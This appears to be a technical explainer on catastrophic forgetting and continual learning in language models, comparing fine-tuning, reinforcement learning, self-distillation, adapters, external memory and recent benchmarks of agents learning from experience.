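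Recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps the internal state at a fixed length. As the shared push grows, the part of the state that identifies the individual person shrinks. At first this helps with the new people, because the model's individual guesses about them are wrong. Once the model has learned their cities, the push also suppresses correct answers, so training reverses it and the model can recall the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow, lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared part of the change from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

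After OLMo 2, a pretrained language model with 1 billion weights, learned about invented people with random employers and cities, its recall of real facts it already knew collapsed and then recovered. After it learned which companies make certain real products, its recall of the old facts did not recover. A likely reason is that the type of product hints at the type of manufacturer, so the weight change shared by the new facts stays useful and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Removing the single direction also made the model lose some of the new facts, so it is more useful for diagnosing forgetting than for fixing it.

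Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on an artificial language with six ways of expanding each symbol, then continued training it on text that used only three of them. The model soon stopped producing the other three but could still interpret them in its input. It lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

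They trace the two speeds to two kinds of movement in the weights. The new data push steadily in one direction, so after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ the weights have moved a distance proportional to $\eta t$. Random differences between batches push back and forth, and the distance they cover grows only as $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to move a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{steady}}\propto\frac{d}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\propto\left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

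With steps a tenth of the size, the model should take ten times as long to change its behaviour but a hundred times as long to lose the underlying knowledge. Experiments at three step sizes matched this prediction. If training stops as soon as the new behaviour appears, smaller steps should therefore preserve more of that knowledge. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights slowed or prevented the loss without delaying the change in behaviour.

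The same pattern appeared in a small model that learned English and French and then trained on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, a little French training quickly restored the language, but after that the model relearned it much less easily. Measuring how easily a model relearns is the savings test that Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed in 1989, and it separates hidden from erased knowledge better than a single accuracy score. In larger models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, Luo, Lee and colleagues found the two speeds of forgetting only in some cases.

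## 2025 to 2026: training on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate answers from another source, such as a person or a stronger model. In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers, and training makes each one more or less likely. Reinforcement learning usually works this way. Since 2025, several groups have found that reinforcement learning causes far less forgetting than SFT, though they disagree about why and about which other methods have the same advantage.

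Suppose a network is given a picture of a 4 and has to output a digit, and any even digit counts as correct. It starts with a probability of 50% for 4, 10% for 6 and 40% for 9. Training it to imitate an example answer of 6 pushes the probability of 6 towards 100%. If the network instead trains on its own correct answers, it ends up at about 83% for 4 and 17% for 6, because it initially outputs 4 five times as often as 6. Both methods teach it the task, but imitation changes it much more.

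KL divergence puts a number on the change. For old probabilities $p$ and new probabilities $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

This gives 2.30 for imitating the 6 and 0.51 for training on the network's own correct answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that no other solution that is always correct diverges less from the starting point. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges to this solution.

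### Forgetting at equal new-task performance

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. This avoids rewarding methods that forget little because they learn little. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can.

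The reinforcement learning runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated tests barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT) those scores fell, and in mathematics even small gains came with considerable drops.

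The researchers studied what determines forgetting in a smaller experiment. A network learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained on the digits alone. Its KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, predicted how much it forgot about clothes. A curve fitted to the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method was used. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, even when weighted by the Fisher information that EWC uses, and changes in the hidden activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

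The researchers then chose digit labels that were always correct but kept the divergence as small as possible. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from the solution it reached, which SFT could also reach with the right labels.

This measure needs only the starting model and the new data, whereas weight penalties and GEM need some information from the old tasks. The idea is similar to learning without forgetting, which also tries to preserve the old outputs on new inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger change on the new task should damage old abilities, and they tested only models of moderate size.

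### How reliable the prediction is

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap between the methods. They trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested each on the other subjects and on harder mathematics and safety. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the answers used for SFT. The table shows the average percentage points gained on the trained task and lost on the others. A negative loss is an improvement.

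| Model and training task | SFT: gained | SFT: lost elsewhere | GRPO: gained | GRPO: lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
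| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Switching off GRPO's optional KL penalty made little difference in most cases. Models trained with an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group learned less than those trained with GRPO, but usually showed similarly little forgetting. Chen and colleagues concluded that the on-policy data protected the models from forgetting.

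They were less convinced by KL divergence as a predictor. Over 18 runs with two small models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain 27% of the variation. But this figure pools three tasks on which the divergence had very different scales. It reached 1,255 on arithmetic and no more than 48 on general knowledge, while the losses were of similar size. The correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both arithmetic and general knowledge when each task is calculated separately from the same published numbers.

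Much of that comes from the large gap between GRPO and SFT. Divergence predicts forgetting less well among the SFT runs. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model lost 14.0 points on general knowledge after imitating correct answers it had written before training, and 11.9 after imitating the larger Llama model. Its divergence was 3.0 in the first case and 9.2 in the second, so it lost more in the run where it diverged less.

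The poor result for a model's own earlier answers is surprising, because in theory a model should be trained on correct answers sampled from its starting version. A likely reason is that five answers per question cover little of what the model could have generated, and training on them repeatedly makes it favour those particular wordings. As the model changes, the stored answers also stop matching what it would generate. When Chen and colleagues collected new answers before every pass through the data, the model matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step.

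However, in a simulation with simple probability distributions, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already did. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and it can hardly teach a fact that the model would never guess, such as the name of a town hit by a recent earthquake.

### Teaching a model with its own prompted answers

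*Self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT) aims to combine on-policy training with example answers. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to use information in its input without changing its weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question, as the finished model will, while the teacher also sees the example answer.

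1. The student writes its own answer to the question.
2. The teacher reads the question and the example, with an instruction to respond in its own words. It then goes through the student's answer and, at every token, gives its probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so the teacher improves slowly too.

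For a question $x$ and an example $c$, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi$ is the teacher and $y$ is an answer the student has written. In practice, swapping the two distributions at each token worked better, so the experiments used that version.

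The teacher can be much better than the student even though they start as the same model. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without an example answer in the prompt and for 100% with one. The prompt also changed the model's behaviour less than SFT did (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

Shenfeld and colleagues tested new knowledge using articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended. Their indirect questions were about consequences, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid.

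| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

In another experiment, one model learned tool use, science questions and medical questions in sequence. With SFT, its score on each skill dropped when training on the next one began. With SDFT, it kept all three skills and most of its general abilities, but training needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and took four times as long.

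SDFT also needs a model that learns well from its prompt. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with SDFT than with SFT, but SDFT was 4 points better with 7 billion weights and 7 points better with 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text". Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed this.

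### Slower learning on other models

*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable to SDFT. It tested the method on four models and proposed a variant, gold-conditioned distillation (GCD). In GCD the teacher is still given the example answer, but the student doesn't generate any text. Instead, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of the example answer, whereas SFT treats the example's next token as the only acceptable one.

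The first number in each cell is the average gain on four new tasks, and the second is the average change on five general tests after training on tool use, one of those tasks. Both are in percentage points.

| Starting model | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | +22.3 / −4.7 | +17.1 / −2.7 | +24.1 / −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | +18.0 / −5.0 | +9.7 / −1.6 | +19.7 / −4.3 |
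| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +22.5 / −2.0 | −6.6 / 0.0 | +23.1 / −1.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | +12.6 / −2.8 | +10.5 / −4.5 | +14.1 / −2.4 |

The 17.1 is calculated from the four separate scores because the average printed in the paper doesn't match them. SDFT preserved old abilities better than SFT in three of the four models but learned less in all four. With Llama, SDFT left the average score on the general tests unchanged, but the average on the new tasks fell. Zhu and colleagues argue that SDFT struggles in unfamiliar subjects because the student's answers are often wrong, and a teacher reading a wrong answer gives poor guidance. GCD avoids that problem and learned the most, but it preserved old abilities only slightly better than SFT.

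### Four subjects in sequence

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Its teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message, or sees a correct solution the model has already found. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on programming problems. The model scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO.

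They also reported that SDPO avoids catastrophic forgetting. The average score on tests outside programming was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO and 41.8 after GRPO. SDPO's loss is small, but the result comes from one training task, and the two methods differ by only 0.6 points.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave both methods a much harder test in *Denser ≠ Better*. They trained a Qwen3 reasoning model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, then science, then tool use, then programming. The table gives the model's average score on ten benchmarks after each stage. The frozen teacher's weights never change, while the fast teacher's weights move 5% of the way towards the student's at every update.

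| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, fast teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Programming | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

The model trained using SDPO with a frozen teacher learned quickly at first. After the mathematics stage it solved 56% of competition problems, compared with 45% for GRPO and 33% before training. By the end of training it had fallen back to 34%, and its score on the tool-use test had dropped from 49% to 10%. With the fast teacher, the model stopped giving correct answers altogether. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the teacher picks up the student's errors and then trains the student on them.

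The digit example shows how SDPO can cause forgetting even though the student trains on its own answers. The teacher still determines which way training moves the student. Suppose the student answers 4, which is correct, but the teacher has seen a solution that says 6. The teacher favours 6, so training pulls the student towards 6, much as imitation would. Wang and colleagues prove that a target of this kind is at least as far from the starting model as the closest solution with the same success rate, and usually further.

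The test probably put SDPO at an unnecessary disadvantage. Wang and colleagues used Hübotter and colleagues' learning rates, which made SDPO's steps ten times as large as GRPO's and may explain some of the extra forgetting. The teacher's update speed also matters. Hübotter and colleagues had already found that training eventually diverged if the teacher always used the student's latest weights, so they slowed the teacher down. In one version, it moved only 1% of the way toward the student's weights at each update. Wang and colleagues found that 1% worked best in mathematics, but a frozen teacher was better for tool use. In their mathematics tests, refreshing the teacher every ten steps worked better than either freezing it throughout or updating it quickly.

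The results also depended on the model. OLMo 3, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, started at 46.0 and, after the same four subjects, scored 45.6 with the frozen teacher and 59.9 with GRPO. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model fell from 51.6 to 11.6 after three subjects with SDPO, and to zero with ordinary SFT. GRPO was the only method that improved all three models. SDFT's good three-skill result came from an older Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a teacher that saw expert answers, so it doesn't contradict these findings, but it can't be taken as typical of self-distillation.

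### Teachers that have seen the solution

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. A teacher that already has the solution doesn't need to do this. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that models trained to imitate such a teacher can stop doing it too. They trained five reasoning models on mathematics with a teacher that saw the full solution. All five got worse on competition problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

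The smallest of these models, with 1.7 billion weights, gives the cleanest comparison:

| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0% |
| The same model, with the solution | 30.8% |

The student wrote the answers in all three training runs, so the drop came from what the teacher was shown. A teacher shown only the final answer did less damage than one shown the whole solution. Models whose teacher was shown the whole solution wrote shorter answers, with fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". They did as well as before, or better, when the limit was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but lost their advantage when they could write up to 39,000. Kaur and colleagues tested one round of training in a subject the models already knew, so the results concern the loss of an existing skill, not learning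 in sequence. The results also suggest another reason why studies of self-distillation disagree, because many of the favourable ones used models that answer briefly or trained with reasoning switched off. When Kaur and colleagues switched it off during training, a model with 4 billion weights scored 59.0%, against 59.1% before.

### Low-rank adapters

Developers can also limit how much of a model changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer with an $m\times n$ weight matrix $W$, the model uses

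$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ is an $m\times r$ matrix and $A$ an $r\times n$ matrix, and $r$ is small. If $m$ and $n$ are 4,000 and $r$ is 16, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The change can only act along 16 directions, so it has less room to interfere with what the model already does. Taking the adapter away restores the original model exactly.

While the adapter is in use, though, the model computes with the sum of its original weights and the adapter, and even a small addition can worsen its answers on old tasks. Zhu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Biderman and colleagues on why LoRA can forget less, but count it among the methods that still trade new learning against old abilities. Training one adapter on many tasks in turn is risky. Li, Liu and colleagues used this as the plain fine-tuning method in their comparison of memory methods, and on the larger model it scored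 well below every method with a memory. Using a separate adapter for each task avoids this, but then something has to choose the right adapter for each question, as with PackNet and progressive networks.

A low-rank limit can also help after training. Wang and colleagues took the model that SDPO had trained on mathematics, kept only the 16 strongest directions of the change in each weight matrix, and halved their size. This reduced the model's average loss outside mathematics, relative to the starting model, from 0.9 points to 0.1. Its score on competition problems fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, still above the starting model's 32.7%.

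## 2025 to 2026: learning after deployment

Developers apply all the remedies described so far before they release a model. Transformer's early 2026 magazine article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights of a leading language model stay fixed after release. Telling the model it made a mistake doesn't change them. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static, with knowledge that ends at a fixed date.

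A model with frozen weights can't forget, but it lacks cumulative learning, in which each job leaves the learner better prepared for the next. A new employee may need days to work out how a company's database is organised, but then answers later questions quickly. A frozen model has to work it out again for every question, unless something outside the weights stores what it learned.

Extra computation alone doesn't let a model learn after deployment. The 2026 survey *Continual Learning in Transition* points out that a model that tries several answers and picks the best one improves that answer but is itself unchanged afterwards. To learn, a system has to save some change. Storing a new fact isn't enough either. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* examines whether a system can also revise beliefs that the fact has made outdated, combine the fact with what it knew before,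 and use it when a question only hints at it.

### Memory outside the weights

The simplest substitute for changing the weights is to keep the whole history in the model's input, called its context, and rely on in-context learning. Several companies now offer models that accept one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. But a model may make poor use of a long input well before it reaches the limit, and the history normally disappears when the session ends.

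Agents (models that act through software tools) can also write notes to a file and read them before the next job. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5 model improves its outputs using its own notes. With retrieval, the system stores many records in a database and adds only those that seem relevant to the input. Nothing overwrites the old records, and a person can read, correct or delete any of them. Old records can still go unused, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls functional forgetting. For example, if a system fetches the ten best matches and newer records push an old one to eleventh place, the model does not receive it.

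Compression makes room by shortening the history. The system can replace old text with a summary, but it can't later recover what the summary left out. It can also compress text into numbers, as in the Cartridges method, which trains a small add-on to stand in for a long document while the main model stays frozen.

A model that stores a lesson in its weights doesn't have to reread it each time, as it would with a stored note, and may apply it more broadly. But a lesson in the weights is much harder to find, trace to its source or remove if it was wrong, and the update can damage other abilities.

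### How much experience helps

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much today's systems gain from experience. It has six sequences of problems: fixing bugs in a codebase, mapping radio transmitters, estimating patients' survival from clinical studies, querying an unfamiliar database, playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecasting furniture sales. In each sequence, early problems reveal something that helps with later ones. Experts checked that each set-up was realistic.

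The database task has 40 questions about product reviews. The database has obscure names, such as a column "vrf" for verified reviews, and it lists prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the experimenters rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

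A strong model could score well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its memory and once with a reset after every problem. The difference in average reward $\bar r$ is the gain, which they divide by the room for improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}}-\bar r_{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r_{\text{reset}}}$$

If a system scores 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with memory, and the maximum is 1, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. A system that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also gets 25%. A separate measure, normalised reward, compares every system with the same GPT-5.4 model without memory, so a high starting score also raises it.

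The table shows 8 of the 12 systems. "Full history" is plain in-context learning. The notepad lets the model keep its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a written playbook. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress their history when it gets long.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
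| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems on most tasks. Their results clearly support this for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 tied with the full history on gain when both used GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are wide (6 and 9 points for those two).

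The best system also learned unevenly, gaining most on sales forecasts and radio transmitters and little on the clinical studies, the codebase or poker. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) described two typical failures. One agent concluded from its first feedback that its sales forecast was too high and lowered it, then concluded from the next feedback that it was too low and went back to its original mistake instead of settling in between. Another had a notepad but dismissed useful definitions from an earlier clinical study as irrelevant.

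The best system's 25% gain is measured against a theoretical maximum, not against what a person would have learned. In at least one task, even a perfect learner couldn't reach that maximum. The radio task counts all 13 channels from the first scan, although some of them are almost entirely silent for the first 30 scans. There are no scores yet for people on the same tasks, so the size of the shortfall is hard to judge.

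The benchmark also leaves out methods that change the weights, which Asawa and colleagues hope to add. Its sequences contain only 12 to 120 problems, which Asawa suggests may be too few to expose the limits of in-context learning.

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench*, a test the company helped build, still listed the same 12 systems, none with a model newer than April's Claude Opus 4.7. Its figures differed slightly from those in the paper. The full history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, shared the top gain of 24.1%, and Mem0 was ahead of the full history on GPT-5.4, at 22.4% against 18.9%.

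### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research group, tests newer models by having them play part of the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. One playthrough takes people two to four hours. Epoch AI gives the models the rules, a card database and a map, encourages them to take notes, and tells them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all scored far below the expert human baseline of 20 points out of 21.

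Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. In the standard set-up, eight are for practice and two are scored. The models' weights stay fixed throughout, so whatever they learn must be in their notes and context.

This is the best evidence so far that frozen models can learn from practice, but it comes from one game. Learning from ten plays of the same game is easier than working out which lessons from one problem apply to a different one.

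### Research agents start faster but rarely finish better

In November 2026, Qin, Deng and colleagues tested that harder case in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. Five agents had to build prediction models for nine sequences of three to five related problems, including forecasts of electricity use and traffic, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one version the agent kept its conversation, files and code from one problem to the next, and in the other it started each problem from nothing.

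They measured each agent's final score and how quickly it found good solutions. The speed measure is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the whole time limit, with zero until it has a valid solution. An agent that finds a solution worth 0.8 after 10 of its 30 minutes and never improves on it gets 0.8 × 20/30 = 0.53. If it finds the same solution after 5 minutes, it gets 0.67, which is 13 points higher for the same final score.

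| Agent | Final score without experience | Gain in speed measure | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |

Experience improved all five agents' scores on the speed measure, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a clearly better result. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with experience led by 24 points on average, but the lead had shrunk to 1.2 by the deadline. Most of the early lead came from reaching a valid solution sooner, about nine minutes sooner for Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of that earlier start and of a better first solution, the gain turned negative for all five agents, so experience had not improved their search after the first solution.

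Some experience did build up on the artificial problems, where four of the five agents had a larger average speed advantage on every later problem than on the first. The smaller gains are uncertain because Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its speed gains varied by up to 7.1 points between runs, more than the average gain of either Sol or GPT-5.4.

They also tested written lessons alone by starting each problem with a fresh agent, which got summary cards from earlier problems in the same sequence, cards from an unrelated sequence, or none. Relevant cards gave three of the agents better first solutions than unrelated ones, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but made their search less efficient. Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse. Final scores hardly benefited, and for two agents unrelated cards helped the final score about as much as relevant ones. Those two may have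 gained more from general advice, or just from having notes to read, than from anything specific to the problem.

### Interference between stored lessons

Storing memory outside the weights prevents new training from overwriting old knowledge, but old and new lessons can still interfere with each other. Qin and colleagues saw agents that kept using an approach because it had worked before, or replaced a robust solution with an overfitted one.

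Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, studied an agent that repairs code and stores useful instructions for later. If the agent keeps all its instructions in one store, an instruction that helps with one type of repair can hurt on another. Sorting the instructions by type, and retrieving only those for the current type, raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 with everything else held fixed. In a larger comparison over 27 sequences, the agent with sorted memory scored 0.063 higher than one with shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, so sharing the memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

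As with PackNet and progressive networks, though, the agent needs the problem type to pick the right store. In this test the problem types were known and recurred, which may not be the case after deployment.

Adding memory usually helps. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten agent set-ups across ten models, and every set-up with memory beat the same agent without it. But adding a separate memory system on top of the agent's built-in notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

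Whether a test can detect such differences depends on how its problems relate to each other. *AGENTCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, compared sequences built so that the solution to an early problem can be reused later, for example as part of a larger program, with ordinary sequences without that guarantee. On the ordinary sequences, different memory designs performed similarly, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. The controlled sequences separated the designs more clearly by how well they learned new things. A poor result on an ordinary benchmark may therefore only show that there was nothing to carry over. Conversely, a design that does well when every lesson is reusable may do harm when few are. Real work contains both kinds of sequence, in proportions that probably vary a great deal between jobs.

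### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Almost all these tests compare one kind of memory with another. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) put memory and weight changes through the same tests, using one model, Qwen3 with 8 billion weights. It compared eight methods from four families:

- Prompting methods leave the model alone and rewrite its instructions (GEPA) or a playbook (ACE).
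- Supervised methods train on examples, either plainly (SFT) or with self-distillation (SDFT).
- Reinforcement learning methods were GRPO and SDPO.
- Compression methods were Cartridges and in-place test-time training, which adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

In the first test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA, which updates the prompt, improved the finance score by almost 40%, but that score fell almost to its starting level after the biology stage. Updating a prompt can therefore cause as much forgetting as updating weights. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

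The second test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. The model had to learn the changes without disturbing facts that had stayed the same. Answers were scored by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA learned the most changes, reaching 0.24, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With SDFT, the best method in the first test, the score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that trained the weights, only GRPO improved on changed facts without losing stable ones, though its average gain was 1.6 points. All these scores are low, so none of the methods reliably updated facts.

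In the third test, models predicted whether a company's share price would rise in the 30 days after its annual report, training on one year of reports at a time from 2015 to 2020. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. GRPO got worse, because rewards based on share prices are mostly noise, while SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But as training moves forward, fewer future years are left to test, until only 2020 remains, so the rise could be due to that year and not to the method.

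In the fourth test, an agent worked through chains of steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Plain SFT on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from 0% to 40%, but the trained model completed 6.7% of ten-step chains.

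No method was best in all four tests. The study's versions of two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO, differ from the originals, so its results don't show how well the original methods work. Its SDFT uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which makes it closer to Learning without Forgetting than to the original SDFT, where the teacher reads an example answer. Its SDPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which the original does not. The study also used one fairly small model with reasoning switched off, so its ranking may not hold for the models that companies deploy.

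### Nested Learning and the sleep framework

Some researchers want to build learning into the model itself instead of adding it to a finished one. Asawa doubts that a model trained to be frozen is the right starting point and would rather train one from the outset to keep learning. Google has published two proposals of this kind.

*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, arranges a model's parts by how fast they change. Fast parts adapt at once to new input, and slow parts change little. The idea resembles McClelland and colleagues' theory of a fast memory and a slow one. The theory's simple learning rule shows the effect. For example, a fast weight might move halfway towards each new value and a slow one 1% of the way, with both starting at 0. After ten experiences with the value 1, the fast weight is at 0.999 and the slow one at 0.096. After ten more with the value 0, the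 fast weight falls to 0.001 and the slow one to 0.086. The slow weight learned much less than the fast one but kept most of what it learned.

Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope on this principle. They compared it with Transformers, the standard design for language models, and with modern recurrent models on predicting text and using long inputs. They also tested how the number of memory levels affects in-context learning on long documents, and how to adapt an existing model so that it can keep learning. Hope beat standard Transformers on several of these benchmarks. However, it has only 0.76 to 1.3 billion weights, and according to the magazine Transformer, the tests didn't cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the magazine that the idea was not new and that the method probably just makes a model "forget a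 little bit less". Behrouz also doubted that it would be enough.

Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni announced the sleep framework on 27 October 2026. It adds a sleep phase to continual learning that is meant to let a language model integrate new facts and improve its reasoning without catastrophic forgetting. The toy example shows why a model might need such a phase, since neither weight alone had both learned the lesson and kept it. The hard part is repeating the process. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained by self-distillation improved after one subject but fell below its starting level after four, so results from one or two rounds of sleep would be weak evidence of how the method performs over many.

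### Three forecasts

People in the industry disagree about how much this matters. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. The case for their view is that much of a worker's value comes from learning on the job, and the substitutes are limited. A small add-on to a frozen model can handle a modest change, but not a whole new profession. Continual Learning Bench and the study of research agents both fit this view, since experience helped the systems they tested less than one would expect it to help a competent person.

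Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The strongest support for both views is the board game, where models went from not improving with practice to improving substantially within the year.

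Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called continual learning the "ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people. He expects larger and better systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special solution. Qin and colleagues' results give this some support. Opus 5 scored 79.9 with no experience, slightly more than the roughly 78 that the older Sonnet 4.6 scored after learning from earlier problems.

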